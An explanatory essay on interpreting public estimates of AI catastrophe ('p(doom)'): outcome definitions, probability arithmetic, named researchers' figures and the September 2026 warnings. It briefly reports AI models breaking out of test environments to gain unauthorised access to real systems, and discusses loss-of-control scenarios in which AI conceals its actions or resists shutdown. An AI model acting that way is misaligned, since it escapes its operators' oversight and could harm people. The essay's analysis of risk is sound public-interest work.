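# How Likely and How Bad: Judging Public Claims About Loss of Control Over AI and Benign Outcomes

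## What a stated probability of AI catastrophe means

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that used to require human judgment, such as writing, programming or planning. Some of the people who build it expect future systems to reach superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Some of them also fear that such systems could escape human control and kill or permanently disempower humanity. Others expect the change to go well or to be fairly ordinary. People on every side state these expectations as percentages. In September 2026 a senior researcher at the AI company Anthropic put the odds of human extinction within ten years above 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) covers the online panic around that warning.

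A stated probability of AI catastrophe works differently from an accident rate or a weather forecast, though it looks similar. Two people who give the same figure can have very different futures in mind. To interpret the figure, readers need terms for the possible outcomes and a little arithmetic.

### Losing control, and what could follow

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes loss of control as a situation in which AI systems act outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The review concentrates on active loss of control, where AI systems undermine oversight, for instance by concealing what they do or resisting shutdown. It separates this from passive loss of control, where people gradually lose control because they rely so heavily on AI for important decisions.

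Other definitions are looser, which changes what a stated probability means. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the research group Apollo Research, point out that this loss need not be irreversible. They also quote a US Senate bill whose definition includes an AI system that "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming". If that wording is taken literally, AI systems meet it every day, and the probability of loss of control under the bill's definition is already close to 100%.

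Stix and colleagues propose grading events by how severe they are and how hard they are to stop. Deviation, the mildest grade, is harm that people contain fairly easily. Bounded loss of control is great damage that people can still contain, though doing so may take a lot of money and effort. Strict loss of control is maximal and permanent damage, such as extinction. The scheme is useful for sorting incidents, but Stix and colleagues leave out disempowerment as too uncertain, though it is a large part of what many people fear.

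What happens to people after they lose control of AI is a separate question from the loss itself. Speakers have roughly the following outcomes in mind.

| Outcome | Do people survive? | Does humanity still decide its own future? |
|---|---|---|
| Great benefit | Yes, and they live much better | Yes |
| Benign change of an ordinary kind | Yes, no worse off than before | Yes |
| Ordinary harm | Nearly all do | Yes |
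| Mass death | Many do not | Possibly, after a recovery |
| Disempowerment | Perhaps nearly all, perhaps few | No, permanently |
| Extinction | No | No |

The top two rows are benign outcomes, in which advanced AI leaves humanity in control and no worse off, whether the change is dramatic or ordinary. AI already causes ordinary harm. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) cites a public database of over 1,000 incidents in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, including car crashes and biased hiring decisions.

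A 10% threshold for catastrophe can refer to deaths or to people affected. Forecasting studies define a global catastrophe as the death, within a five-year period, of more than 10% of the people alive at its start, which today would mean over 800 million deaths. Grey and Segerie also use a figure of about 10% of the world's population, but they count people affected, so mass unemployment could meet their threshold even if nobody died.

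Existential catastrophe covers the bottom two rows, which are human extinction and a permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, add a variant in which civilisation collapses and the survivors can never rebuild enough of it for a viable future. They argue that none of these outcomes implies another, and that evidence for severe disruption is only the start of an argument for any of them.

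People could lose control for good and still be alive, and one way this could happen is gradually. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that steady progress in AI could be enough, even if no machine plots anything. Firms and governments replace people with machines that do the work better, and once human labour matters little, there is less pressure on institutions to serve people. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits, for example, has less need to keep its citizens content. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes control slipping away through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions", each of which saves time or money. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, describes how the same hypothesis applies to culture, where AI-made content comes to shape what people value, and to politics, where the result is an effective AI-run bureaucracy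 that gives citizens no say.

Sienicki and Sienicki count a loss of control as disempowerment only when people have no realistic way to regain it. Everyone might still be healthy and even rich. The hard part of the argument is showing that the loss is permanent. People often hand over decisions while keeping the power to take them back, and even a long period without control does not establish that they have lost that power for good.

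A sudden takeover might leave survivors too. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* concludes that large fractions of humanity would die but that literal extinction seems unlikely, though it cautions that the topic is very speculative. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that whatever wrecks the world's institutions would need some further mechanism to kill everyone, because people are scattered across the planet and depend on modern infrastructure to very different degrees. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by contrast, suggests that survival could be at risk because keeping humans alive and well takes substantial resources, and a humanity without influence might eventually lose its claim on those resources. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) allows for both extinction and survival, and its irrecoverable cases short of extinction range from dystopias to the complete marginalisation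 of humanity.

Nobody has data on an AI takeover, so estimates of its probability rest on arguments about plausibility. Existential catastrophe by definition includes extinction, since an extinct humanity can't decide its future, so its probability is at least as high as that of extinction and may be many times higher. Extinction could also happen without loss of control, for example if a person used a perfectly obedient AI system to design a pathogen.

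### Where "p(doom)" came from

P(doom) is the informal name for a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, after the mathematical notation for the probability of an event. The programmer Tim Tyler appears to have used it first, in a May 2009 comment on LessWrong, a web forum whose members like to attach probabilities to their beliefs. People there and AI researchers used the term as shorthand, partly as a joke. It spread widely in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and well-known AI scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to warn the public.

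"Doom" has no agreed definition. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) defined p(doom) as the probability that superintelligent AI destroys humanity. Just over a year later, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* used a wider definition and cautioned that some speakers mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society.

In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, Isaac King (2024) listed some of the meanings he had seen for p(doom). It could mean the chance that AI kills everyone within five to ten years, or within 80 to 200 years, or the chance that everyone dies shortly after somebody builds artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work a person can), or shortly after superintelligence. King thought the term was harmful and advised people worried about AI to drop it and, with general audiences,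 talk about risk in plain language. One reader objected that people who are told a technology is risky reply that every technology is risky and humanity is still here, which is hard to answer without discussing how likely and how bad the outcome is. This objection seems right, and it is a reason to keep using numbers and to state what they refer to.

### A probability for something that has never happened

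Most familiar probabilities come from counting. An insurer, for example, works out what share of past drivers crashed. Nobody can count past AI catastrophes, so critics of p(doom) often call it meaningless.

The objection that one-off events have no meaningful probability has a respectable history. On the frequency view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*, a probability is a proportion of cases. If a coin is tossed only once, that proportion is either 0 or 1, whatever the coin's bias. The frequentist Richard von Mises accepted this limit and held that "probability of death" means nothing when applied to one person. This is a serious drawback, because it rules out a doctor's estimate for a particular patient as well as every estimate about AI.

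An estimate based on counting past cases also depends on which cases are counted. A man's estimated chance of living to 80 will differ depending on whether it comes from the records of men, of non-smokers or of male non-smokers. The choice is starker with AI, where one could count new technologies, none of which has ended humanity, or species that met a more capable competitor.

The alternative is subjective probability, a number that expresses how strongly someone believes something will happen. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti defined it precisely through betting. If a ticket pays £1 if an event occurs and nothing otherwise, a person's probability for the event is the price at which they would be equally willing to buy or sell the ticket. For example, someone whose probability is 10% thinks 10p is a fair price. This definition also applies to events that can't be repeated, such as a particular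 election.

Someone who bet on human extinction and won could not collect the winnings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records a man in Britain who, at the solar eclipse of August 1999, placed a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended. Philosophers avoid this problem by asking only what price a person regards as fair for a bet, whether or not any money changes hands.

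A person's probabilities are coherent if no set of bets at the prices they imply would guarantee that person a loss. Suppose someone puts extinction at 5%, disempowerment with survivors at 10%, and the chance of one or the other at 12%. The last figure should be 15%, because the two outcomes exclude each other. Using tickets that pay £1 if they win, an opponent could sell this person one on extinction for 5p and one on disempowerment for 10p, then buy one on "one or the other" from them for 12p. The person would lose 3p whatever happens, because the payouts cancel if either outcome occurs and no ticket pays out if neither does.

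Coherence is a weak test, though, because a person can be coherent and nearly certain of something absurd. Weather forecasters face a stricter test, since it should rain on about one in ten of the days to which they give a 10% chance of rain. A single number about the end of humanity can't be checked this way, so a listener has to rely on the speaker's reasons and on how well they have judged other things. Hinton has described figures of this sort, presumably including his own, as gut feelings.

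Ignorance alone does not justify a 50% probability of catastrophe, or any other number, because dividing probability equally among the possibilities gives different results depending on how they are described. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a factory that makes cubes with sides up to one foot long. With no other information, the chance that a cube's side is under half a foot seems to be 1/2. Applying the same reasoning to the area of a face gives 1/4 for the same cubes, and applying it to their volume gives 1/8. Similarly, a person who divides the future of AI into doom and no doom gets a 1/2 chance of existential catastrophe, while a person with the same evidence who divides it into extinction, disempowerment and a benign outcome gets 2/3.

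Some people give a range, such as 5% to 50%. In betting terms, they would buy a ticket that pays £1 if the catastrophe happens for 5p or less, sell it for 50p or more, and not trade at prices in between. The width of the range shows how unsettled their belief is, so a newspaper that prints only the upper end changes what they said.

### Median and mean

When many people give a probability, reports usually summarise the answers with a median or a mean. If five people answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 82%, the median is 5%, the middle answer when the answers are put in order. The mean is 20%, the total divided by the number of people.

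Four of the five people gave a figure below the 20% mean. If the most worried person cut their answer from 82% to 32%, the mean would fall to 10% and the median would not change. The median is therefore the better guide to what a typical respondent thinks, though the mean also reflects how worried the most worried person is, which may be worth knowing if that person has good reasons. Answers about AI catastrophe tend to be similarly lopsided, with many low figures and a smaller number of high ones, so a claim about what "the average expert says" is uninformative unless the reader knows whether the average is a mean or a median.

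### What to ask of a number

People are most often confused about which outcome the speaker means. A comment under King's essay imagines two people who both think disempowerment is very likely and extinction is unlikely. One reports a p(doom) of 90% because she counts disempowerment, and the other reports 5% because he counts only deaths. They think they disagree about what will happen, but they actually disagree about whether losing control would be acceptable. A contributor to *taboo p doom*, a LessWrong discussion, complained that the word "doom" also lumps together the death of everyone and a future in which everybody alive has a very good life but humanity never achieves most of what it could have. Some moral theories treat the second outcome as an immense loss, though few people who hear "doom" on the news would.

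A stated probability also depends on which causes of catastrophe it covers. Grey and Segerie sort AI risks into misuse, where people deploy AI to do harm; misalignment, where a system pursues goals its makers did not intend; and systemic risks, which arise from how AI fits into economies and institutions. An estimate for misaligned AI alone should be lower than an estimate for all three. King also noticed people using p(doom) for dangers that need not involve AI, such as nuclear war and climate change.

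A probability of catastrophe means almost nothing without a time period. King mentions a podcast host who apparently means the chance that AI will ever kill humanity. The period matters as much for small harms as for large ones. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) shows this by comparing the chance that one interaction with an AI system causes harm with the chance that at least one does so during a year. In an invented example, if each conversation independently carried a one-in-a-million chance of serious harm and people held a million conversations a year, the chance of at least one serious harm in a year would be about 63%. A company could correctly quote the one-in-a-million figure while a critic correctly quoted the 63%.

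Many figures are conditional probabilities, meaning the probability of one thing if another happens, but other people leave out the condition when they repeat them. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, is a researcher in alignment, the work of making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers or users intend. He wrote that he expected humanity to lose control permanently "if we build superintelligence without more robust alignment", and that most people could die if that loss of control happened. A headline that says he expects most people to die leaves out both conditions.

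The condition people most often leave unstated is what humanity does about the danger. A commenter on *stop talking about p doom*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that p(doom) makes the risk sound like a constant of physics, when effective global regulation might lower it a great deal. Axios reported that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has argued that the higher the risk gets, the more likely humanity is to rally against it. Someone who reasons like Pichai may think the danger severe and still give a low number, because the number already takes that response into account. It helps to ask whether a figure assumes that people carry on as now or averages over everything they might do. Speakers also differ in whether they report the figure their own arguments support or one they have adjusted towards what other informed people believe.

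Finally, a speaker who gives a probability of catastrophe should say whether it is the total danger in a world with AI or the danger that AI adds. Axios suggests imagining Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The comparison shows how alarming a 10% figure sounds outside the laboratories; inside them, Axios notes, it can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. But estimates of aviation risk rest on millions of flights, and a passenger loses little by staying at home, whereas forgoing AI is not obviously safe. Another commenter on King's essay supposed, for illustration, a 5% chance that AI directly causes an avoidable doom and a 15% chance that it averts one that people or nature would otherwise have caused. With those figures, building AI makes humanity safer on balance, which someone who heard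 only the 5% would not know. Other figures could reverse the conclusion.

### Three calculations with invented figures

A 10% chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe within ten years implies a yearly risk of about 1.05%, if the risk is the same each year. With a yearly risk of r, the chance of avoiding catastrophe for ten years is (1 − r)^10. This must equal 90%, so r = 1 − 0.9^(1/10). If that rate held for the 74 years from 2026 to 2100, the chance of avoiding catastrophe would be 0.9^7.4, or about 46%, and the chance of catastrophe would be about 54%. Multiplying 10% by 7.4 gives 74%, which is wrong because a catastrophe that has already happened cannot happen again.

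Now suppose someone else says 10% and means by 2100. The same method gives 1 − 0.9^(1/74), about 0.14% a year.

| Statement | Risk per year | Risk over 10 years | Risk over 74 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| "10% within ten years" | 1.05% | 10% | 54% |
| "10% within 74 years" | 0.14% | 1.4% | 10% |

If one person estimates a 10% chance of AI catastrophe within ten years and another estimates a 10% chance within 74 years, the first sees about seven times as much danger in the coming decade, though a headline would report both estimates as 10%.

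Both conversions assume that the risk is the same in every year, provided catastrophe hasn't already happened. That is doubtful for AI. Many people who worry about AI expect the risk to be concentrated around the arrival of superintelligence and to fall afterwards if humans keep control. If the whole 10% risk came in the first decade, the figure for 2100 would still be 10%, not 54%. If the risk grew as systems became more capable, the figure could exceed 54%. Constant-rate conversion is useful for checking whether two figures are roughly compatible, but we can't use it to work out what a speaker would have said about another period, so it is better to ask them.

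Suppose a person thinks there is a 40% chance of superintelligence by 2100 and a 25% chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 if superintelligence arrives. Multiplying the two gives a 10% chance that both happen by 2100. This calculation is valid only if the 25% applies to worlds in which superintelligence arrives by then and both figures use the same deadline. The two events don't have to be independent, because the 25% already accounts for their connection.

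That 10% is the person's total risk from AI only if they also assume that AI causes no existential catastrophe without superintelligence. If they thought there was a 5% chance of catastrophe in the 60% of cases without superintelligence, those cases would add 3 percentage points and bring the total to 13%. Sienicki and Sienicki warn against a closely related omission, in which an estimate covers only a path through sudden disaster and leaves out gradual disempowerment.

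Someone else might reach the same 10% from an 80% chance of superintelligence and a 12.5% chance of catastrophe if it arrives. Both people would say 10% in an interview. But if superintelligence arrived and they learned nothing else, then under the standard rule for updating beliefs each would adopt their conditional estimate, which is 25% for the first person and 12.5% for the second.

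## Reading the numbers and warnings of named people

In 2023 Paul Christiano estimated a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of someone building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly spoils its future within the same ten years. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes both figures. They are easy to interpret because Christiano named the outcomes, the condition and the period. He gave the second outcome a much higher chance, so he thought humanity could well spoil its future without most people dying.

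Few of the famous numbers come with that much detail. The table lists the best-known ones, with the outcome and period as given in a quotation or news report. Several are second-hand, taken from Axios or from Shendruk's list in *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026).

| Speaker | Figure | Date | Outcome | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel-winning AI scientist | 10% to 20% | Repeated up to 2026 | Human extinction | Three decades in some reports, none in others |
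| Hinton again | More than 50% | 2024 | "The existential threat" | None |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | 10% to 25% | 2023 | Catastrophe on the scale of civilisation | None |
| Amodei again | 25% | September 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | None |
| Elon Musk, chief executive of SpaceX | Up to 20%, or 10% to 30% | By 2025 | "Doom" | None |
| Yoshua Bengio, AI scientist | About 20% | 2023 | "Turns out catastrophic" | None |
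| Eliezer Yudkowsky, writer on AI risk | Over 95% | Listed in 2026 | Human extinction | None |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety scientist | 99.99% | Listed in 2026 | "Doom" | None |
| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs | No number | Listed in 2026 | "Doom" | None |
| Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science at Anthropic | More than 10% | September 2026 | All humans killed | Ten years |
| Neel Nanda, research scientist at Google DeepMind | At least 10% | September 2026 | Human extinction | None |

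Most of these figures are quoted without a time period. Hubinger gave one in his post, and news reports in December 2024 described Hinton's 10% to 20% as the chance of extinction within three decades, though later reports often leave out the three decades. Other speakers may have had a period in mind, but a reader who sees only the number in a news story can't tell.

Hinton's own reasoning leads him to a figure above 50%, but he lowers it to 10% to 20% to allow for the views of colleagues who worry less than he does. According to Axios, he told CNN that "anybody who estimates probabilities like that is really just making a wild guess". He has not withdrawn the estimate, though. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) records that in September 2026 he told the BBC's Newsnight programme that a 10% chance of extinction was reasonable. If he says 20% one month and 10% the next, that is not good evidence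 that he has changed his mind.

Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports that an interviewer at a summit in Washington asked Amodei for his p(doom). He said he really hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well". None of his quotes in Axios mention extinction or a date. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* took him to mean a broad class of disasters, including badly misused AI and threats to the systems society depends on. That reading fits the 10% to 25% he gave on a podcast in 2023, which covered misuse and conflict between states as well as faulty models. Because his 2025 figures add up to 100%, he either counted middling outcomes as good or bad, or wasn't trying to divide up the possibilities exactly. In both cases, the 25% is too rough to use in much calculation.

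Musk, who puts the risk at up to 20%, also said in July 2025 that "most likely it'll be good". The two statements are consistent, but a headline could use either. Bengio's 20% is three years old. When he gave it, he was asking people to convince him that he need not worry, and he said nobody had. Figures that old deserve caution because people change their estimates. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said in 2023 that his p(doom) was above 80%, up from about 20% two years earlier.

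Yudkowsky and Yampolskiy are both nearly certain of doom, but Yudkowsky's 95% leaves a 5% chance of escape, which is 500 times the 0.01% left by Yampolskiy's 99.99%. Hinton attributed 99.999% to Yudkowsky in a video, but *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on Yudkowsky's website, has a note responding that this would be "an insane degree of confidence". The page also calls a single p(doom) defeatist, because the number doesn't show whether the speaker thinks the world can't prevent catastrophe or thinks it can but won't. The book's title also makes a conditional claim, that everyone dies *if* anyone builds superintelligence.

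LeCun says any estimate would be a wild guess and calls doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". A listener can't turn that into a number without LeCun's estimate for nuclear war. Other statements sound numerical but contain even less information. NDTV's *Anthropic Co-Founder Warns There Is 'Non-Zero Chance' AI Could Kill Everyone* reported that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke at Oxford in May 2026 of a "non-zero chance" that AI kills everyone. Even a one-in-a-billion chance is non-zero, so the phrase alone commits him to almost nothing. Clark clearly meant a risk worth acting on, though, since he also said humanity would be better off slowing down.

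### September 2026

The best-known warning of 2026 came from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. On 6 September he wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

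Two days later Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He was 27 and worked on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from vast amounts of text. In seven posts on X he wrote that Anthropic and his former employer, OpenAI, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He also wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that senior people soften their language for the press while admitting fear in private. Coxon gave no probability; he was reporting other people's belief that this *could* happen.

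Stanciuc (2026) notes in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure it operates under, not fake. Coxon argued that private companies should not decide alone whether to develop such systems, and suggested that the remedy might include a temporary ban on making models more capable.

Less than 90 minutes after the thread began, Hubinger replied that Coxon was right. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote, and he personally thought it ">10% within the next decade". He added that Anthropic was doing what it could, but that "we do not yet have a plan" for aligning superintelligence. Hubinger used "we" for the belief that AI could kill everyone and for the missing plan, but "I personally" for the number. Anthropic has not adopted 10% as its estimate. He also described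 the risk from existing models as low, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026). He was worried about systems that might soon improve themselves.

Fortune (2026) reported that Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, also wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Joe Benton, also of Anthropic, called Coxon's account broadly accurate. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI was more guarded, writing that he didn't know his probability of literal extinction but thought humanity would need to be quite lucky at the current pace.

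The statements that followed from better-known people are easy to lump together as extinction warnings, and their content differs a good deal:

- Christiano saw "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", in words that Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes. He gave a rough period and no number, and the outcome is loss of control.
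- Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, imagined AI agents that earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks. "A genuine loss of control event is entirely possible if we do not act," he wrote. He did not predict that anyone would die, and his condition was that people do nothing.
- Nanda put the chance that AI could lead to human extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high". He said it in a video for the nonprofit Palisade Research, which The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* covered on 29 September.

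Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI replied immediately to the Associated Press, whose report Fortune ran as *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). The blogger paddo collected the later responses in *I Agree With Jacob* (2026). Anthropic told CBS that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", and OpenAI declined to comment to three outlets. On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to pace its development, and the next day he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." They agreed more about the danger than about the remedy. Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting the training of models, whereas Coxon had raised the idea of a temporary ban on the kind of progress that training brings.

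### Candour, a gaffe or marketing

Many people saw Hubinger's post as a disastrous slip. Others saw it as marketing by fear, since Anthropic was weeks from selling shares to the public at a valuation that Axios put at up to $2 trillion. They reasoned that investors would think a product able to end the world must be very powerful, and so worth funding. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, argues that a decade of such talk has made the leading companies richer, because investors put in more money each time. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken state proposals for mandatory outside audits, and said technology companies have long told the public one thing while paying lobbyists to seek the opposite.

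The timing of Coxon's thread shows that it was planned. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before the first post, and three accounts that cover AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes. As paddo notes, anyone who leaves a job with a message to deliver might arrange this. The planning shows that Coxon wanted attention, which he presumably would if he thought everyone might die.

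Hubinger's earlier writing is strong evidence that he did not invent the worry for the share sale. Ten months before, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, posted under his username, evhub (2025), he wrote that current models were pretty well aligned and that he remained very worried about future ones. He adapted that essay from a document for colleagues inside Anthropic, to whom he had no shares to sell. Telling buyers that the maker had no plan for controlling the product would also be a strange way to advertise it. Another Anthropic employee, Drake Thomas, wrote that he would burn his equity for a 1% better chance of surviving, and that the fear was not "galaxy brained marketing". He could say this without giving anything up, so it is weaker evidence than Hubinger's essay.

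Anthropic also planned to warn investors in its share offering that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Reuters. This is weak evidence for either side, because companies list dangers in such documents partly to prevent investors from later suing over undisclosed risks.

Hubinger and Coxon most likely said what they believed. His post may still have been a gaffe in the view of Anthropic's press office, and it may still have helped the company by making its technology look formidable, since sincere beliefs can be commercially convenient. Whether 10% is a good estimate depends on arguments about AI, not on anyone's motives.

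### How a figure changes when people repeat it

On 11 September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs some of the most careful studies of AI risk, announced a new set of forecasts in *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The announcement opens with the claim that Amodei had estimated "a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades", and links to an Axios article from the year before. In that article Amodei gave no time period and described the outcome as things going "really, really badly", which the institute narrowed to extinction.

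The first change probably came from Axios, which told readers that p(doom) means the probability that AI "destroys humanity". Anyone skimming the article could attach that definition to Amodei's number, although he had rejected the term and chosen his own words. The error matters because the institute then compared his 25% with an expert panel's 2% by 2050 for an AI-related catastrophe, which its studies define as the death of at least a tenth of humanity. Readers would conclude that Amodei thinks extinction, the worse outcome, is more than ten times as likely as experts think mass death is, which he may believe but hasn't said.

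Shendruk made a different mistake while criticising such numbers. Her article correctly quotes Hubinger's post, including "within the next decade", but a few sentences later it refers to "the greater than 10% chance that AI will destroy us by 2030". Ten years from September 2026 is September 2036. She probably confused Hubinger's "next decade" with Coxon's "end of the decade". The Irish Times made the same mistake in its headline, *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026).

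Under the constant-rate conversion from the previous section, a 10% risk over ten years is about 4.4% by the end of 2030, so the misquotation roughly doubles Hubinger's estimate. It probably exaggerates by more than that, because he thinks today's models pose a low risk and fears what comes later, which suggests he would put the risk by then below 4.4%.

Retellings of a warning can change its verbs as well as its numbers. Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, points out that Coxon's "could" marks a possible outcome, and worries that people who repeat the warning turn it into a date. The headline over Marcus's article denies that AI "is going to" kill all humans by 2030, which Coxon had not claimed. Grouping people in a list can also distort their views. Zeteo's headline listed nine experts as warning that AI could kill us all very soon,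 but one of them, Wolfe, had written that he didn't know his probability of extinction.

Most of these errors take a few minutes to catch. Someone who wants to repeat a figure can find the speaker's own words and check the outcome, the period, any conditions and the verb. When the original can't be found, it is better to leave the quotation out. paddo did this with a remark attributed to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, calling Coxon's thread outlandish.

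### How much weight to give the speaker

Once the wording is right, a listener still has to decide how far to trust the person. Hubinger made two claims in his post with very different support. He leads alignment science at Anthropic, so when he reports that the company has no plan for aligning superintelligence, he is describing his own field and workplace. The 10% figure also depends on judgments about how fast AI will improve, how governments will respond and whether a hostile system could kill everyone. His job gives him no special knowledge of the last two. Although the number got the headlines, I would give much more weight to his admission about the plan.

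Marcus makes a similar distinction about Coxon, whose three years at OpenAI and Anthropic qualified him to report what people there think, but not to predict how a war between humans and machines would go. Critics attacked his experience more crudely. *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) reproduces a reply from the political scientist Ian Bremmer, who was surprised that Coxon could be so definite "after six weeks on the job". Coxon had joined Anthropic only that summer, but he had previously spent more than two years at OpenAI, and Anthropic's own staff confirmed his account.

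The limits of expertise apply equally to people who offer reassurance. LeCun's knowledge of machine learning does not make him an authority on how institutions cope with a new technology, and Marcus is no more a specialist in warfare than Coxon is. Shendruk goes further, saying studies show that experts' guesses are no better than anyone else's. But the passage she quotes, from a survey of AI researchers, reports only signs that experts are not accurate forecasters across the range of questions asked. That is a reason to discount their figures, but it does not establish that a random member of the public would do as well.

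Money can bias a speaker in either direction. An executive may gain from making AI sound powerful, or from persuading legislators that only a few responsible companies should build it, but may lose if a frightened public demands a ban. People who play down the danger have interests too. LeCun, for example, runs an AI company. So do people who warn of doom. Yudkowsky has a book to sell, and Marcus estimates that such people have attracted close to a billion dollars in funding. Statements that go against the speaker's own interests are more informative. Coxon reportedly left Anthropic before any of his shares vested, which is good evidence that he meant what he said, though people have given up money for mistaken beliefs.

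Selection is harder to notice because it concerns people who said nothing. An employee who thinks the risk is negligible has little reason to post about it on the day a colleague resigns, so nine worried posts could appear whether most employees are worried or only a few are. Anna Wang of Anthropic wrote that alarm was common among her peers, which is some evidence, but she had not counted them. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* quotes eleven people, all of whom signed the same statement about extinction. Apart from two very wide ranges, none of the probabilities on the page is below 20%. The site exists to support a book that argues for near-certain doom, and LeCun does not appear. Surveys, covered in the next section, try to ask everyone in a defined group.

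Selection can also make worry look less common than it is. People who find the danger intolerable may refuse to join an AI company or leave it, and many who stay have come to accept the work. But Anthropic's founders presented it from the start as the safety-minded company, so it attracts people who already take the risk of catastrophe seriously. Nobody knows which effect is stronger.

The September statements were not independent of each other either. Hubinger's 2025 essay thanks Benton, Marks and Thomas for discussions and comments, and all three spoke up after Coxon's thread. Because these four colleagues have discussed the subject for a year, their views are closer to one considered opinion than to four.

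Social pressure made warnings milder before September and may have made them stronger afterwards. Coxon complained that executives phrase things "to sound sensible", and former and current staff told Palisade that laboratories celebrate people who build new models more than people who urge caution. Once Hubinger had spoken, agreeing with him became easier. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, describes another mechanism, the availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as readily as a false one. Coxon's thread drew 169 million views within days, about 28 times the 6.1 million for a similar resignation post by Jan Leike of OpenAI in 2024, but the evidence for it was not stronger to the same degree. Statements from before the wave, such as Pachocki's essay and Christiano's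 figures from 2023, are therefore better evidence of what people think without public encouragement.

### Joint statements without a number

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that called for making the reduction of extinction risk from AI "a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including Hinton, Bengio and Christiano.

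Anyone who signed the statement accepted that AI could cause extinction and that the risk is large enough to deserve serious public effort. The statement contains no probability, date, mechanism or policy. Hendrycks signed it with a p(doom) above 80%. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, also signed it. When an interviewer asked him in 2011 for the chance of extinction soon after human-level AI, he answered "maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and doubted that anybody had a good estimate. Someone at 1% could sign in good conscience, since even a 1% chance of losing everyone justifies great effort to reduce it. Signing did not commit anyone to stop building AI, and many signatories continued to. The statement did exclude people who thought the danger too remote to bother with. *Existential Risk?*, a letter that the education company DeepLearning.AI published a week later, objected on those grounds and called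 for a conversation about realistic risks instead.

The Future of Life Institute's statement of October 2025 goes further, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. The signatories endorsed a policy, and they may have different reasons for supporting it. One may expect extinction, while another may object to mass unemployment or to a handful of companies deciding for everybody else, so it would be wrong to count the signatures as votes for a high p(doom). Signatories have also accepted that the ban could end, because the statement sets conditions for lifting it.

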